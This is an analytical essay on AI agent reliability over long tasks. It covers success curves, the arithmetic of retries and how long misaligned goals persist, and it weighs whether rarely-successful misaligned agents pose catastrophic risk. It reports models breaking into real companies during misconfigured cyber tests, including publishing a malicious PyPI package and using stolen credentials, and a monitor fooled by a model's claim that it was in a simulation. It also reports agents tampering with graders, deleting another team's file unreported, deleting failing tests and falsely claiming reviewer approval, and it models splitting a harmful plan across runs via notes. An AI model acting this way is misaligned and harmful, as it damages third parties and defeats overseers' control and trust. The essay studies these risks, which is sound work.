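Under the constant-hazard curve, the agent's chance of success halves with every extra T50 of task length. Under the Weibull curve, each further halving takes a larger increase in length than the last. On the logistic curve, once a task is already very long, each doubling of its length reduces the chance of success by a little under half, so the agent keeps a real chance of success on extremely long tasks.

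The value of κ matters as much as the choice of curve. With a κ of 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range for leading models, the chance of success at ten times T50 drops from 6 to 0.4 percent. With a κ of 0.37, the value for humans, the chance rises to 20 percent, and it is still 2 percent at a hundred times T50. Ord pointed out that people would therefore do better than AI agents on very long tasks even if both had the same T50.

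METR's data aren't enough to show which curve is right. The longest tasks in the older suite take 30 hours, so it can test an agent at ten times its T50 only if that T50 is three hours or less. In his March 2026 note for METR, Barry wrote that the right-hand end of the curve is "not meaningfully constrained". To tell a 6 percent success rate from a 12 percent one with reasonable confidence, an evaluator would need about 175 different tasks of the same length, far more than the suite has. The much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November could help, particularly if METR also ran older, weaker agents on them.

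Some of the extreme predictions are hard to believe. GPT-2 had a T50 of two seconds, and a logistic curve with METR's average slope predicts that it would complete one-hour software tasks about once in 660 tries. That seems far too high for a model that often drifted off topic within a paragraph. The constant-hazard curve's predictions are probably too low at more moderate lengths, since Hamilton found a pooled κ below 1 for every model. A few percent is a reasonable guess for the success rate at ten times T50, but there is little basis for any guess at a hundred times T50.

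The disagreement matters less for a task of any fixed length as horizons grow. The next table shows the chance of completing one working month (167 hours) of tasks like METR's.

| Agent's T50 | Constant hazard | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 in 10^25 | 1 in 19,000 | 2% |
| 12 hours | 1 in 15,000 | 3% | 9% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 22% |

For an agent with a T50 of two hours, success on a month-long task is either practically impossible or merely unusual, depending on the curve. METR's latest update implies that the best models have a T50 of roughly a working week. A month is only about four times that, so even the harshest curve gives such an agent a one in 18 chance of success.

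### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt doesn't change the odds of the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

To find how many attempts bring this chance up to some target c, set the formula equal to c and solve for n:

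n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

If p is 1 percent, the agent needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and 298 for a 95 percent chance. The 69 matches the chain of steps described earlier, but here repetition helps the agent because it needs only one success. At $168 a run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins in the British hacking test, 298 attempts would cost about $50,000.

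For a task ten times as long as T50, the formula gives an even chance of at least one success after six attempts on the logistic curve, 11 on the Weibull and 710 on the constant-hazard curve. At a hundred times T50, reaching an even chance takes 38 attempts on the logistic curve and about 41,000 on the Weibull, while no realistic number would be enough on the constant-hazard curve.

But a 1 percent success rate can also come from an agent that always solves 1 percent of tasks and never solves the others. If it tries each task once, its results look the same as those of an agent with a 1 percent chance on every task. However, its chance of solving a randomly chosen task is still 1 percent even with 298 attempts.

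Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. If the success rate p varies from task to task, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^n over the tasks. Putting the average success rate into the simple formula gives an upper limit on this chance.

When successes are rare, even a little variation in success rates among tasks of the same length makes repeated attempts much less likely to help. Barry tried a version of METR's model in which each task's success rate varies around the rate predicted by its length. He assumed a correlation of 0.1 between attempts at the same task, where 0 means the attempts are independent and 1 means they always have the same outcome. If the average success rate is 1 percent, 69 attempts then give an 18 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 50 percent if attempts were independent. With 298 attempts, the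 chance is 28 percent instead of 95 percent, and it takes nearly 19,000 attempts to reach 50 percent.

Variation between tasks can also cause an agent's occasional successes far beyond its T50. The imaginary agent from the discussion of falling hazard rates, for example, has a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard half of its tasks and eight hours on the easy half. Its T50 over all tasks is about an hour and a half. On 15-hour tasks, which are ten times as long, it succeeds 14 percent of the time, almost always on easy ones. With ten attempts at each 15-hour task, it succeeds at least once on 48 percent of them, compared with 77 percent if every task gave it the same 14 percent chance. More attempts can't raise the 48 percent much above 50, because the agent has almost no chance on the hard half.

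The variation that raises an agent's average success rate on very long tasks therefore also reduces how much the agent gains by retrying. Combining the optimistic end of a success curve with the formula for independent attempts will overestimate the chance of succeeding within several attempts, unless the agent's hazard rate actually falls within each task.

### How often does a failure repeat?

Agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the METR tasks near its horizon, never passed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it has an even chance on each task with mixed results, its first attempt at a randomly chosen task succeeds 50 percent of the time. After one failure, the next attempt succeeds 17 percent of the time, after two failures 10 percent, and after three 6 percent. The chance keeps dropping because each failure makes it more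 likely that the task is one the agent never solves. Five attempts give it a 66 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 97 percent if each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance.

Models other than GPT-5 show the same pattern. The 83 percent of run sets that Nguyen and Fithian found to be all passes or all failures came from 26 AI models and tasks of all lengths. They therefore gave less weight to a model's extra runs at the same task, since an eighth failure adds little information after seven.

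Attempts can still be independent in a narrower sense. If a coin is drawn from a bag of differently biased coins, its tosses are independent, but someone who doesn't know its bias should expect more tails after seeing ten in a row. An agent's attempts at the same task may work this way, with the task in place of the coin. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, assumes only this narrower independence when it uses repeated runs to estimate how often fresh attempts at the same task would all succeed.

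### At least once, or every time

Researchers now often report two numbers alongside the ordinary success rate. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, which is the better measure when one success is enough. *Pass^k* is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which matters to an employer who needs dependable work.

Evaluators estimate both pass^k and pass@k from more than k runs. For example, an agent might pass three of ten runs on a task. Those ten runs form 45 possible pairs. Both runs pass in three of the pairs, so the agent's pass^2 is 3/45, or 7 percent. Both fail in 21, which leaves 24 pairs with at least one pass, so its pass@2 is 24/45, or 53 percent.

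*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs on a set of 500 real software repairs. The table gives its results for two coding models, which used different scaffolds. The figures in brackets are what five attempts would produce if the model had the same chance of success on every repair.

| Model | One attempt | At least once in five | Every time in five |
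|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% (88%) | 15.5% (0.5%) |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% (99%) | 49.1% (10%) |

Retrying helped both models, but much less than the simple formula predicts. Both models were also far more consistent than the formula predicts, because they passed some repairs nearly every time.

The remaining variation came from small differences near the start. Two runs at the same repair often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. Setting the model's temperature (which controls how randomly it chooses words) to zero did not make the runs identical. For DeepSWE-preview, it also lowered the success rate on a single attempt, from 31 to 20 percent with one of the scaffolds, so reducing randomness doesn't necessarily make an agent more reliable.

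Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. They found that agents with similar average success rates can gain very different amounts from retrying.

| Model | One attempt | At least once in 20 | Tasks never passed | Tasks always passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79% | 106 | 241 |
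| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 94% | 31 | 68 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 4.7% | 25% | 378 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 did almost equally well on a single attempt. Allowing 20 attempts raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate by 13 percentage points and Kimi-K3's by 37. GPT-6 Astra's results were the same in all 20 attempts on three-quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3's results varied on four-fifths of them. GPT-6 Astra is the safer choice for an employer, but Kimi-K3 is more likely to succeed eventually at a task picked at random. Average success rates alone would not show this difference, and ranking the agents by the share of tasks they complete on every attempt would put them in the wrong order for anyone who needs only one success.

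Mistral-Large-3 is the closest of these to an agent working far beyond its horizon, because it usually failed. Twenty attempts raised its success rate about fivefold. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, twenty attempts would have raised the rate to more than 60 percent.

Smaller tests also found both kinds of agent. *Bank-World* gave three models eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. An Opus model passed six tasks on every attempt and failed eight on every attempt, while a Gemini model passed none on every attempt and failed only six on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on multi-stage analyses. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra was as likely to succeed at least once in three attempts as it was to succeed all three times, so it must have either passed or failed each task all three times. On another type, 11 of the 13 agents did not get a single task right on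 all three attempts, and the benchmark's analysis found that the failures recurred from one attempt to the next.

All of these tests have too few repeats to measure very rare successes well. An agent with a 1 percent chance of solving a task would fail it 20 times in a row 82 percent of the time, so it might solve some of the "never passed" tasks if given a few hundred attempts. As *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) explains, pass@k with a large k shows whether an agent can ever solve a task. Its version of the measure also limits the number of rounds in which the agent can act during each attempt. It is essential to know this limit for long tasks, because even a thousand attempts will fail if they all stop before the agent could finish the work.

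An agent could also vary its attempts by switching models. On Li and colleagues' booking tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 50 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 68 percent, although Opus 5 did slightly better overall. If two models fail for different reasons, switching after a few failures is likely to help more than trying the same one again.

### Recognizing a success

An agent that retries has to know when to stop. In Li and colleagues' test, 85 percent of the failed attempts ended as if the agent had finished the job. In 67 percent of them, the agent had also changed a record and its last step had produced no error message. These attempts would have looked like successes to an observer who did not check the records.

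The rarer real successes are, the more accurate the check has to be. Suppose an agent keeps trying until a check accepts its work. The check accepts every real success, but it also accepts a failed attempt with probability f. The chance that the accepted attempt is a real success is then

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

| Failures wrongly accepted (f) | Average attempts before stopping | Chance that the accepted attempt is real, if p = 1% |
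|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 91% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |
| 67% | 1.5 | 1.5% |

A check that wrongly accepts one failure in ten would stop this agent after about nine attempts, usually with a failure. An agent that took the absence of error messages as proof of success would hardly benefit from retrying. To end with a success most of the time, an agent needs a check that wrongly accepts failures at a lower rate than the agent succeeds on a single attempt.

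On some tasks, success can be checked almost perfectly. A password either opens an account or doesn't, and a computer can verify a formal proof. It is much harder for an agent to tell whether it has chosen a good research direction or persuaded someone for long enough to matter. Retrying is therefore most useful for the kinds of work that agents already do best.

Checking parts of a task is even more valuable. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent that must start over after each failure needs 1,024 attempts on average to complete a task ten times as long as its T50. If it can divide the task into ten parts of one T50 each, check each part and repeat only the parts that failed, it needs an average of two attempts per part, or 20 in all. This works only if the agent can return to the end of the last successful part, which is easy with a saved copy of a program but often impossible in a conversation.

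### Starting again from the same place

Li and colleagues restored every record to its original state before each attempt, because changes left over from one attempt would have made the next one's results unreliable. In a real company, a second attempt would start wherever the first one ended. In 43 percent of the failed attempts, the agent had made an unwanted extra change, such as altering a record unrelated to the request. Without a reset, the next attempt would have had to notice and undo that change before it could succeed.

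A failed attempt can make the task impossible from then on, for example by deleting a file that the task needs, using up the budget or alerting someone who then stops the agent. This limits retrying in the same way as a bad check, and the same formula applies if f is the chance that a failure does this. If one failure in ten does, an agent with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has only a 9 percent chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts it plans.

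An agent that learns from a failure, for example by keeping notes on what went wrong, may have better odds on its next attempt. Li and colleagues' results don't reflect this benefit, because each attempt began in a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

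## Would a misaligned goal last as long as an assigned task does?

METR measures time horizons on tasks it assigns to agents, and developers train agents on much the same kinds of work. The instructions usually stay in front of the agent throughout the run. A misaligned goal lacks this support, and the agent must keep pursuing it without reminders for as long as the plan takes, often while doing other work. An agent that could complete a month-long assigned task might therefore drop its own month-long plan after a day.

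### Adding the two hazards

A misaligned plan can fail because the agent fails at the work, at a hazard rate λ_work, or because the agent drops or changes its aim, at a hazard rate λ_goal. If both rates are constant and independent, the chance that neither has happened by length t is

exp(−λ_work × t) × exp(−λ_goal × t) = exp(−(λ_work + λ_goal) × t).

The rates add up. A half-life is ln 2 divided by the rate, so the combined half-life T follows from

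1/T = 1/T_work + 1/T_goal.

If each half-life is ten hours, the combined one is five.

| Half-life of the work | Half-life of the goal | Combined half-life | Chance of completing a 40-hour plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours | 0.4% |
| 40 hours | 10 hours | 8 hours | 3% |
| 400 hours | 10 hours | 9.8 hours | 6% |
| 40 hours | 400 hours | 36 hours | 47% |

An agent pursuing a misaligned goal can fail at the work or lose the goal, so its combined half-life is always shorter than the half-life for either failure alone. If an agent's misaligned goals last ten hours, making it ten times better at the work hardly helps it complete a 40-hour plan.

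The formula assumes that the hazard rates are constant and that the two kinds of failure are independent. If the hazard rates fall with length, the two success curves still multiply, but the half-lives no longer combine in this way. Two Weibull curves that each have a κ of 0.6 and a ten-hour half-life give a combined half-life of about three hours, compared with five under constant hazard rates, yet the chance of completing a 40-hour plan is 4 percent instead of 0.4 percent. Independence can fail too, because a long and confusing history might make an agent lose its goal and fail at its work at the same time. If the two failures always happened together, the combined half-life would be ten hours, not five.

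The formula also assumes that the agent never regains a lost goal and that it has the goal from the start. If the goal appears in only one run in 50, every probability in the table is 50 times smaller.

Adding a separate hazard for goal loss could also count the same failure twice. An agent that forgets its assignment fails METR's task, so its measured T50 already includes the loss of assigned goals. If a misaligned goal lasted as long as an assigned one, and the work were equally hard, the agent's horizon would be the same for both. The extra hazard matters only to the extent that misaligned goals are lost more easily than assigned ones.

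### How long do agents keep a goal they were given?

No one has measured the half-life of a misaligned goal in long runs, but several groups have tested how well agents keep goals written in their instructions. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had AI models manage a stock portfolio for a fictional firm. They instructed each agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available stocks forced it to choose between the two. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news stories and emails that argued for the other goal without ordering it to switch.

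The drift score, which has a maximum of 1, compares the agent's investments under pressure with those it made without pressure. If the agent put 80 percent of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60 percent with it, its score is 0.2.

All four models drifted. When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. With the emissions goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Adding two sentences that told the agent this was its only goal removed most of the drift.

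In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to pursue profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions, then switch back by itself. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with as many as 64 quarters of profit-seeking first, so its true rate of doing so is probably below one in 80. It did sometimes fail to sell the wrong stocks it already held. Yet the same model had scored above 0.9 when the instructions stated the profit goal less firmly. Even for one model, a goal's half-life therefore depends on how clearly the goal was stated and on what opposes it.

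To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents drift mostly by imitating what they have already done, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

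If that is the cause, a misaligned goal could last when an agent has pursued it openly for hours, because the agent's history is full of examples of pursuing that goal, which it can imitate. But an agent that hides its goal has to fill its history with ordinary work, which would pull it back towards ordinary behavior.

Newer models stick to their instructions much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models or variants, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a similar simulation. None drifted noticeably over 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several adopted its behavior. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

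Some of this drift came from confusion rather than loss of the goal. In the version with a temporary goal, models that took over from GPT-4o mini often identified the right goal and bought the right new stocks, but kept the wrong old ones. In the pressure test, GPT-5-mini stopped making this mistake once the instructions stated that the budget included existing holdings. An experiment that counts such confusion as drift overestimates λ_goal, and in a real run it would be hard to tell which of the two hazards had ended the plan.

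Menon and colleagues also found a goal that outlasted its instructions. They had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the original instructions to make the goal minimizing emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off consistently kept seeking profit. With reasoning turned on, Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. People had assigned the old goal, so it did not start out misaligned, but the test shows that an agent's own history can keep it pursuing a goal after its developers have withdrawn that goal.

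Goals also last longer when they agree with what a model learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing rule and 12 requests in a row, while arguments against the rule appeared in the code's comments. GPT-5 mini hardly ever broke a rule that favored security over speed, but when the rule favored speed over security, it was breaking it in every run by the ninth request. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception to the pattern, as it gave up a privacy rule under pressure. Still, a misaligned goal that an agent picks up during a run, against its training, would probably be fragile. A goal that training had instilled by mistake could last much longer, and Arike and colleagues note that their experiments did not test such goals.

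### Does drift build up like a constant hazard?

In short conversations, a model's drift from its goal seems to level off. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the word choices of three open models departed from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for staying on goal. The further a model had already departed, the less it tended to drift on the next turn, so the departure settled around a stable level. Reminders lowered that level. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it fell from 20.4 to 17.6 on the paper's scale. A goal that behaved this way would often recover after slipping, and the two-hazard formula would underestimate the agent's chances. But the controlled test lasted only eight turns, and a model's word choices are a very indirect sign of whether it has abandoned a goal.

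Very long runs look different. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs where it fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the model's memory was. They resemble sudden, final failures more than a slow drift, but the results don't show whether the agent had lost its goal or only its ability to run the business.

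Developers can help an agent stick to an assigned task by restating the goal or having a second AI system watch for drift. Even then, *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift is hard to catch because it builds up from actions that each look reasonable. An agent with a secret goal would have to remind itself of it, and any notes it left to do so could reveal the goal.

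### Are failures on long tasks random?

Besides following a goal through a single run, researchers can compare many runs of the same task to see whether the agent goes wrong in the same way each time. This work began with an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who argued that fears of misalignment assume a superintelligent AI would also be "supercoherent", pursuing one goal in everything it does. He wrote that people are the smartest creatures around, but they are "a hot mess" of inconsistent behavior.

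Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average behavior, and variance is the scatter around that average. Their measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error. A model that always makes the same mistake scores 0, and one whose mistakes are entirely random scores 1.

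For software repairs, they recorded which tests the agent's code passed. If the code passes a test with probability p, the error on that test is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). The table compares three imaginary agents.

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Random share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes half the tests and never passes the rest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
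| Passes every test half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Passes every test nine times in ten | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, though not every model did every task. The random share of error generally rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took, partly because harder questions take longer. But even on the same question, longer attempts had a much larger random share of error than shorter ones, though they were about equally accurate.

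Random errors made up a smaller share of all errors in larger Qwen3 models on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with model size, but the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which they took to mean that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

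Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their summary of the work gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The finding about size relies on a seriously flawed measure. As the last row of the table shows, the most reliable of the three agents gets the worst incoherence score because nearly all of its few errors are random. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found the same fault in the version of the measure used for multiple-choice questions. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1.0, the maximum incoherence, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. They reanalyzed the original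 data with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On all four, the largest model in each of three families was more consistent than the smallest, even on the hardest questions. The original data therefore give little reason to think that models become less consistent as they grow.

The finding about length is more robust. Models were less accurate on the questions that made them reason longest, which would normally reduce the random share under this measure, but the share rose.

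A blog post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, also objected to the conclusions about misalignment. A model with tiny errors would count as highly incoherent if those errors were mostly random, but it could still pursue a harmful goal extremely well. In reply, members of the Hot Mess team agreed that parts of their writing had overstated the implications and that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The team had not studied whether the errors within a single run fit together.

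That omission matters a great deal for whether goals persist. Suppose an agent does its job in half of its runs and single-mindedly tries to copy itself to another computer in the other half. The measured variance would be high because the agent behaves so differently from run to run, yet in every bad run the goal lasts to the end.

### An accident-prone machine or a plotter?

If failures on long tasks are mostly random, a capable agent that goes wrong is more likely to cause an accident than to carry out a plan, because random errors seldom combine into a plan. If an agent makes ten errors in a task, and each is equally likely to take it in any of four directions, all ten would point the same way in about one of every 260,000 such tasks.

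Models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned give this view some support. Graham and colleagues asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each, including what they would do if they found a way to copy themselves beyond their developers' control. An AI judge sorted the answers to each question into positions that contradict one another. Leading models, among them Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A model trained to write insecure code, which is known to cause misalignment in other areas, averaged about 2.4. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Such a model seems unlikely to stick to a secret plan for a week.

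But these models may be inconsistent because researchers trained them on a narrow set of examples. Some also became worse at arithmetic. When Graham and colleagues mixed harmless examples into the training of two politically slanted models, the models' consistency returned to normal. A developer's ordinary training includes many ordinary examples, so a misaligned goal that arose there might not come with the same inconsistency.

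Random errors also don't show that a goal is absent. METR gave the agents in its tests a goal, and they still fail unpredictably on many tasks near their horizon. Those failures reflect the agents' ability, and an agent pursuing a misaligned goal would make the same kinds of mistakes. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known right answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden goals. They also expect that if developers reward the wrong thing in training, the resulting consistent error will dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink.

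Capability and persistence may also grow together, because an agent can't complete a week-long task if it forgets the task partway through. If an agent's T50 on assigned tasks is 40 hours, as METR's latest update implies for the best models, and failures follow the two-hazard model, then its assigned goals must have a half-life of at least 40 hours. Developers are therefore already building agents that can keep one goal through a working week's worth of tasks. It is unknown whether the same ability would help a misaligned goal persist, but nothing obviously restricts it to goals that developers approve of. Menon and colleagues similarly warn that agents that resist drift could also pursue deceptive goals for longer and be harder to correct.

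A goal also doesn't have to survive one long run if it arises again in each short one. Suppose the work and the goal both have a ten-hour half-life and the plan takes 40 hours. In a single run, the agent would succeed about once in 256 attempts. If the plan is instead split into ten four-hour parts, the agent can start each run fresh, read the notes from earlier runs and attempt the next part. Each attempt at a part succeeds 57 percent of the time, so the whole plan takes about 17 short runs on average, counting retries.

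This requires the goal to appear in every run, in addition to the usual conditions for retrying, such as a reliable check on each part. If the goal appears in only one run in 50, the plan takes about 870 runs. In nearly all of those runs, the agent would have no misaligned goal and might delete the notes or report them.

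## Can a misaligned agent that usually fails still be dangerous?

An employer wants to know how often an agent succeeds, but when a harm can't be undone, it may matter more whether the agent ever succeeds. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from this concern in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, writing that for high-stakes risks "even a single failure can be catastrophic". Here, a failure is a lapse in the model's safe behavior, which for a misaligned agent would be a success.

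### The case that rare success is enough

The argument has three premises. Agents carry out a huge number of runs, and in a small share of them an agent pursues something seriously harmful. Most failed attempts have no consequences, so they don't prevent later ones. A single success does great and permanent harm.

If N is the number of runs, a the share of runs in which an agent attempts the harm, and p the success rate per attempt, then

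expected successes = N × a × p.

In an example with invented numbers, agents carry out a billion runs a year, one run in a million includes a seriously harmful attempt, and 1 percent of those attempts succeed. That makes 1,000 attempts and ten successes a year. If only 0.1 percent of attempts succeeded, there would still be one success a year on average.

When attempts are rare and independent, the chance of at least one success is close to 1 − e^(−E), where E is the expected number of successes.

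| Success rate per attempt | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |

The first tenfold cut in the success rate lowers the chance of disaster by only about a third, but later cuts lower it almost in proportion. An agent's unreliability therefore protects well only once the expected number of successes is well below one. Since the three factors multiply, making attempts ten times rarer would help exactly as much as cutting the success rate tenfold.

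The success rate is the hardest of the three numbers in this example to defend. Suppose the harmful plan would take a skilled person a working year, about 2,000 hours, and the agent has a T50 of 40 hours. The plan is then 50 times as long as T50, and the results of 1,000 independent attempts depend heavily on which of the three success curves is used.

| Success curve | Success rate per attempt | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts |
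|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1 in 10^15 | Less than one in a trillion |
| Weibull (κ = 0.6) | 0.07% | 0.7 |
| Logistic (0.6 per doubling) | 3% | 33 |

The argument therefore works for very long plans only if the success curve has a long tail, or if the agent can check and repeat each part separately. The choice of curve matters much less for month-long plans, because even with a constant hazard rate, the best agents would succeed about one time in 18 on work as tidy as METR's.

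### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

The number of runs is the easiest premise to support. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described a search through about 481 million transcripts, mostly records of its models in training and testing. These came from one company and did not include its customers' use, so a billion agent runs a year across the industry is probably an underestimate.

Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found four incidents involving seven runs. In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computers. The model was told that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner had misconfigured the test and left the connection open.

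In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install code from. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. In another incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's.

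Such break-ins occurred in seven of 481 million runs, or about one in 69 million, but most of the 481 million had no route to a real target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which covered only the first three incidents, counted six runs among 141,006 in which the model could have reached the internet, or one in 23,500. When Anthropic later built a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs.

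These rates differ so much because the share of runs that attempt harm is how often a dangerous situation arises multiplied by how often the agent then acts harmfully. A company that tests an agent on a million ordinary tasks may learn little about how often it acts harmfully in dangerous situations. The 82 percent is also higher than a fixed test would have found, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behavior. Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use.

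The incidents are also only weak evidence that agents pursue misaligned goals. Anthropic found no sign that any model pursued a goal beyond its assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident had accidentally broken its own target and repeatedly tried to give up, but the command to stop didn't work.

Anthropic did find two faults that a misaligned agent could share. The models were reckless, and they interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. In July the company had mostly blamed the faulty setup, because the models said they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it generally still went ahead and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

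Anthropic's search of 481 million runs found none in which the agent had a harmful goal of its own. If the search would have caught every such run, the rate is below about one in 160 million, with 95 percent confidence, which would still allow six attempts in a billion runs. The real limit is higher, because the search began by picking out signs of internet access, and an agent that quietly planted a flaw in its developer's code might not have left any.

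### Do failed attempts pass without consequence?

Much of what the models tried in these incidents failed, and for a long time the failures had no consequences for them. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked its intended target unsuccessfully for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, a phone number to get the address, and money to get the phone number. When it failed to get the money, it found an email provider that didn't require a phone number. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application.

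A single run can therefore contain hundreds or thousands of small attempts, most of which can fail without consequence. The number of runs understates how many attempts such an agent gets, but its success rate per run already includes these retries.

Nobody stopped the runs, which lasted between roughly ten and 34 hours. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations affected by the first three incidents before publishing its July report, and neither had noticed the break-in. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

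Anthropic's newer monitors would do better, but not in every case. When Anthropic tested one that reviews transcripts afterwards, it flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's stated belief that everything was simulated. With the model's reasoning removed from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

These tests ran with the usual safeguards switched off and no one watching for this kind of behavior, so they support the premise for poorly monitored systems. In well-monitored systems, people may respond to a failure by correcting the agent or shutting it down, which would reduce the number of later attempts.

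### Cheating is common, but it isn't a bid for power

Agents misbehave in small ways far more often than they break into companies. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The test has 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant, so individual rates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

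Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the work, meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce and found similar examples. Agents severely evaded oversight in about 2 percent of sessions and severely overstated their success in about 2 percent. Some agents claimed that a reviewer had approved work when none had. One removed a test it couldn't get to pass, then reported that it had converted all the tests.

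Using 2 percent, let alone 62.8 percent, as the formula's share of runs that attempt a catastrophe would be a mistake. A cheating agent acts as if it wants a good score on its current task. Once it has the score, it has no further use for money, computers or freedom from oversight. An agent making a bid for power would want these things because they would help it in later tasks, and it would have to keep working towards them after the current task ended. Cheating also usually takes less work than doing the task properly, whereas a bid for power would be longer and harder than most assigned tasks. A high cheating rate is therefore not evidence that the agent could carry one out.

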